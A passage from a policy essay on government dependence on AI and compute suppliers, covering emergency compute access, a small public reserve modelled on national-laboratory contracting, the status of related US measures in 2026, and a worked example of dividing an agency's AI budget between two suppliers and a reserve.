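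In AI, the interests of the government and the companies may diverge from the start, because the government has less to offer. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for compute, so the $418 million guaranteed in 2005 would cover about ten days. A government could instead make an emergency promise a condition of getting a site or a power connection.

Borrowing compute also takes it from other users. A passenger who loses a flight to the military can usually travel later, but during a large cyberattack, banks and hospitals might need the same machines as the Pentagon to defend themselves. A rule that always put the military first could therefore increase the total damage. The agreements should protect certain civilian users and limit how long each activation can last.

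The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) offers a second, more commercial route by proposing a financial market for compute, like the spot and forward markets for commodities. With a forward contract, an agency could agree today on a price for computing time next year, which would protect its budget against rising prices. In an emergency, though, a seller might prefer to pay compensation and keep the machines, so an agency that needs the compute itself should insist on delivery.

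### A small reserve in public hands

If every supplier fails at once, or all of them refuse to permit a lawful use, the government can rely only on a system it already controls. A small public reserve would provide one, using machines the government owns and models it has the right to run.

In a well-tested arrangement at Oak Ridge and most other Department of Energy national laboratories, the government owns the site and most of the equipment, while a contractor employs the staff and manages the work. If the contractor performs badly, the government can replace it and keep the laboratory. It did this at Los Alamos in 2018, and research continued at the same site with largely the same people. By contrast, NASA could not have replaced SpaceX's managers and kept flying Dragon.

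A contractor can set its own salaries, so this arrangement also partly answers Lockwood's objection that the government cannot hire enough AI specialists. The contractor would still struggle to match the pay at frontier developers, but running an existing model takes far fewer specialists than training a new one.

The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator (2024) proposes using the Defense Production Act to obtain AI chips and build a public cloud with them. The government could buy the chips ahead of other customers and pay from a fund created under the act. Private buyers would then wait longer for their chips.

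Toh and Mullins also want the government to rebuild its own capacity, starting with the data systems that feed military AI. They accept that this would mean upfront costs and some inefficiency for the government. Idle machines are hard to justify when chips are scarce and age quickly, but a reserve of machines would be cheaper to maintain if it ran research that could stop at an hour's notice. Lux, at Oak Ridge, already comes close to this. An emergency clause could give the government the partners' half of Lux's computing time for a few weeks.

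Choosing a model is harder for the Pentagon because the 2026 act bans it from using AI from Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, except under case-by-case waivers. That rules out the strongest open-weight models, so a military reserve would have to use a weaker one or pay an American developer for permanent rights to a closed model.

### What is in force

Most of these ideas are still recommendations or bills:

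| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Likely effect on dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon framework for assessing models | Required by the 2026 act | Makes rival models easier to compare |
| Deadlines for approving cloud software | Required by the 2026 act | Shortens the wait for a new supplier |
| Pentagon ban on Chinese AI | In force, with waivers | Leaves fewer open-weight fallbacks |
| EU rules on leaving a cloud provider | In force | Make moving data cheaper and quicker |
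| Priority access to compute in an emergency | Recommended in July 2025 | Would help if machines were scarce |
| Wider Pentagon cloud contract | Planned | Would reduce reliance on four providers |
| Deployment of new AI within 30 days | House draft, May 2026 | Would make an entry clause more useful |
| Government purpose rights by default | In both chambers' bills in July 2026 | Could let a new contractor continue old work |
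| Competition for large AI and cloud contracts | Senate bill | Would make it harder to favour one supplier |

The last of these is a defence purchasing bill that would require competitive awards in contracts with cloud, data and model providers, according to Congress Docket's *A bill to provide for certain requirements relating to cloud, data infrastructure*. It would apply to companies with at least $50 million in Pentagon contracts in any of the previous five years.

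The American measures in force are mainly instructions to write policies and standards, and they give agencies few new rights against a supplier. One measure, in the 2026 act, may even increase dependence by directing intelligence agencies to identify AI systems that other agencies could reuse. Sharing a system saves money, but one supplier's failure would then affect more agencies.

### How an agency might divide 100 units

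Suppose an agency has a yearly AI budget of 100 units, which would buy 100 units of work from its best supplier. It instead spends 70 on that supplier, 20 on a second one, 4 on tests of switching between them and 6 on a reserve.

Comparing the two plans requires some assumptions. The second model does 10% less useful work for the same money, and its supplier has promised to double its output within a day if asked. The reserve normally runs tests, but in an emergency it can work at a rate of 4 units a year. The agency has 30 units of essential work a year, and the rest of its work can wait.

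In a normal year, the divided budget produces:

70 + (20 × 0.9) = 88 units

The agency gives up 12% of its output. If the best supplier fails, the second doubles its work and the reserve joins in:

(40 × 0.9) + 4 = 40 units a year

The money that the agency is no longer paying the first supplier covers the extra cost.

| | Everything with one supplier | Divided budget |
|---|---|---|
| Work in a normal year | 100 | 88 |
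| Yearly rate while the best supplier is out | 0 | 40 |
| Essential work done during that outage | None | All |
| Yearly rate while both suppliers are out | 0 | 4 |
| Essential work done while both are out | None | 13% |
| Year's total after one 18-day outage of the best supplier | 95 | 86 |

The agency can keep up its essential work for as long as the second supplier maintains the higher rate, so the length of outage it can withstand depends on how long its other work can wait. If ordinary letters have a 60-day deadline, the agency can get through an outage of about two months without missing many deadlines, because it has some capacity left for the letters that are almost due.

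The divided budget produces more total output only if the best supplier is out for more than about 84 days in a year, even assuming that an agency with one supplier could find no replacement in that time. Agencies doing ordinary work replaced Claude within weeks. An office that summarises letters should probably spend almost everything on the best supplier and accept the occasional backlog. A team that defends a live network cannot stop for 18 days, so it may reasonably accept losing 12% of its output.

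The result also depends on the second supplier's promise to double its output. If it could not, the agency would complete only 22 of its 30 essential units of work during an outage. Giving the second supplier 30 units of the budget and the first 60 would solve this. The agency could then do all its essential work during an outage with no increase from the second supplier, and normal output would fall only from 88 to 87 because the two models are nearly equal. If the second model were only half as productive as the first, the original division would produce 80 units in a normal year and could not cover the essential work even after the second supplier doubled its output.

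The reserve is too small to replace both suppliers. At the same cost per unit of work, covering all essential tasks would take 45 units, almost half the budget. The agency would do better to choose a second supplier that uses a different cloud from the first, and keep the reserve for the few tasks that cannot stop even for a day.
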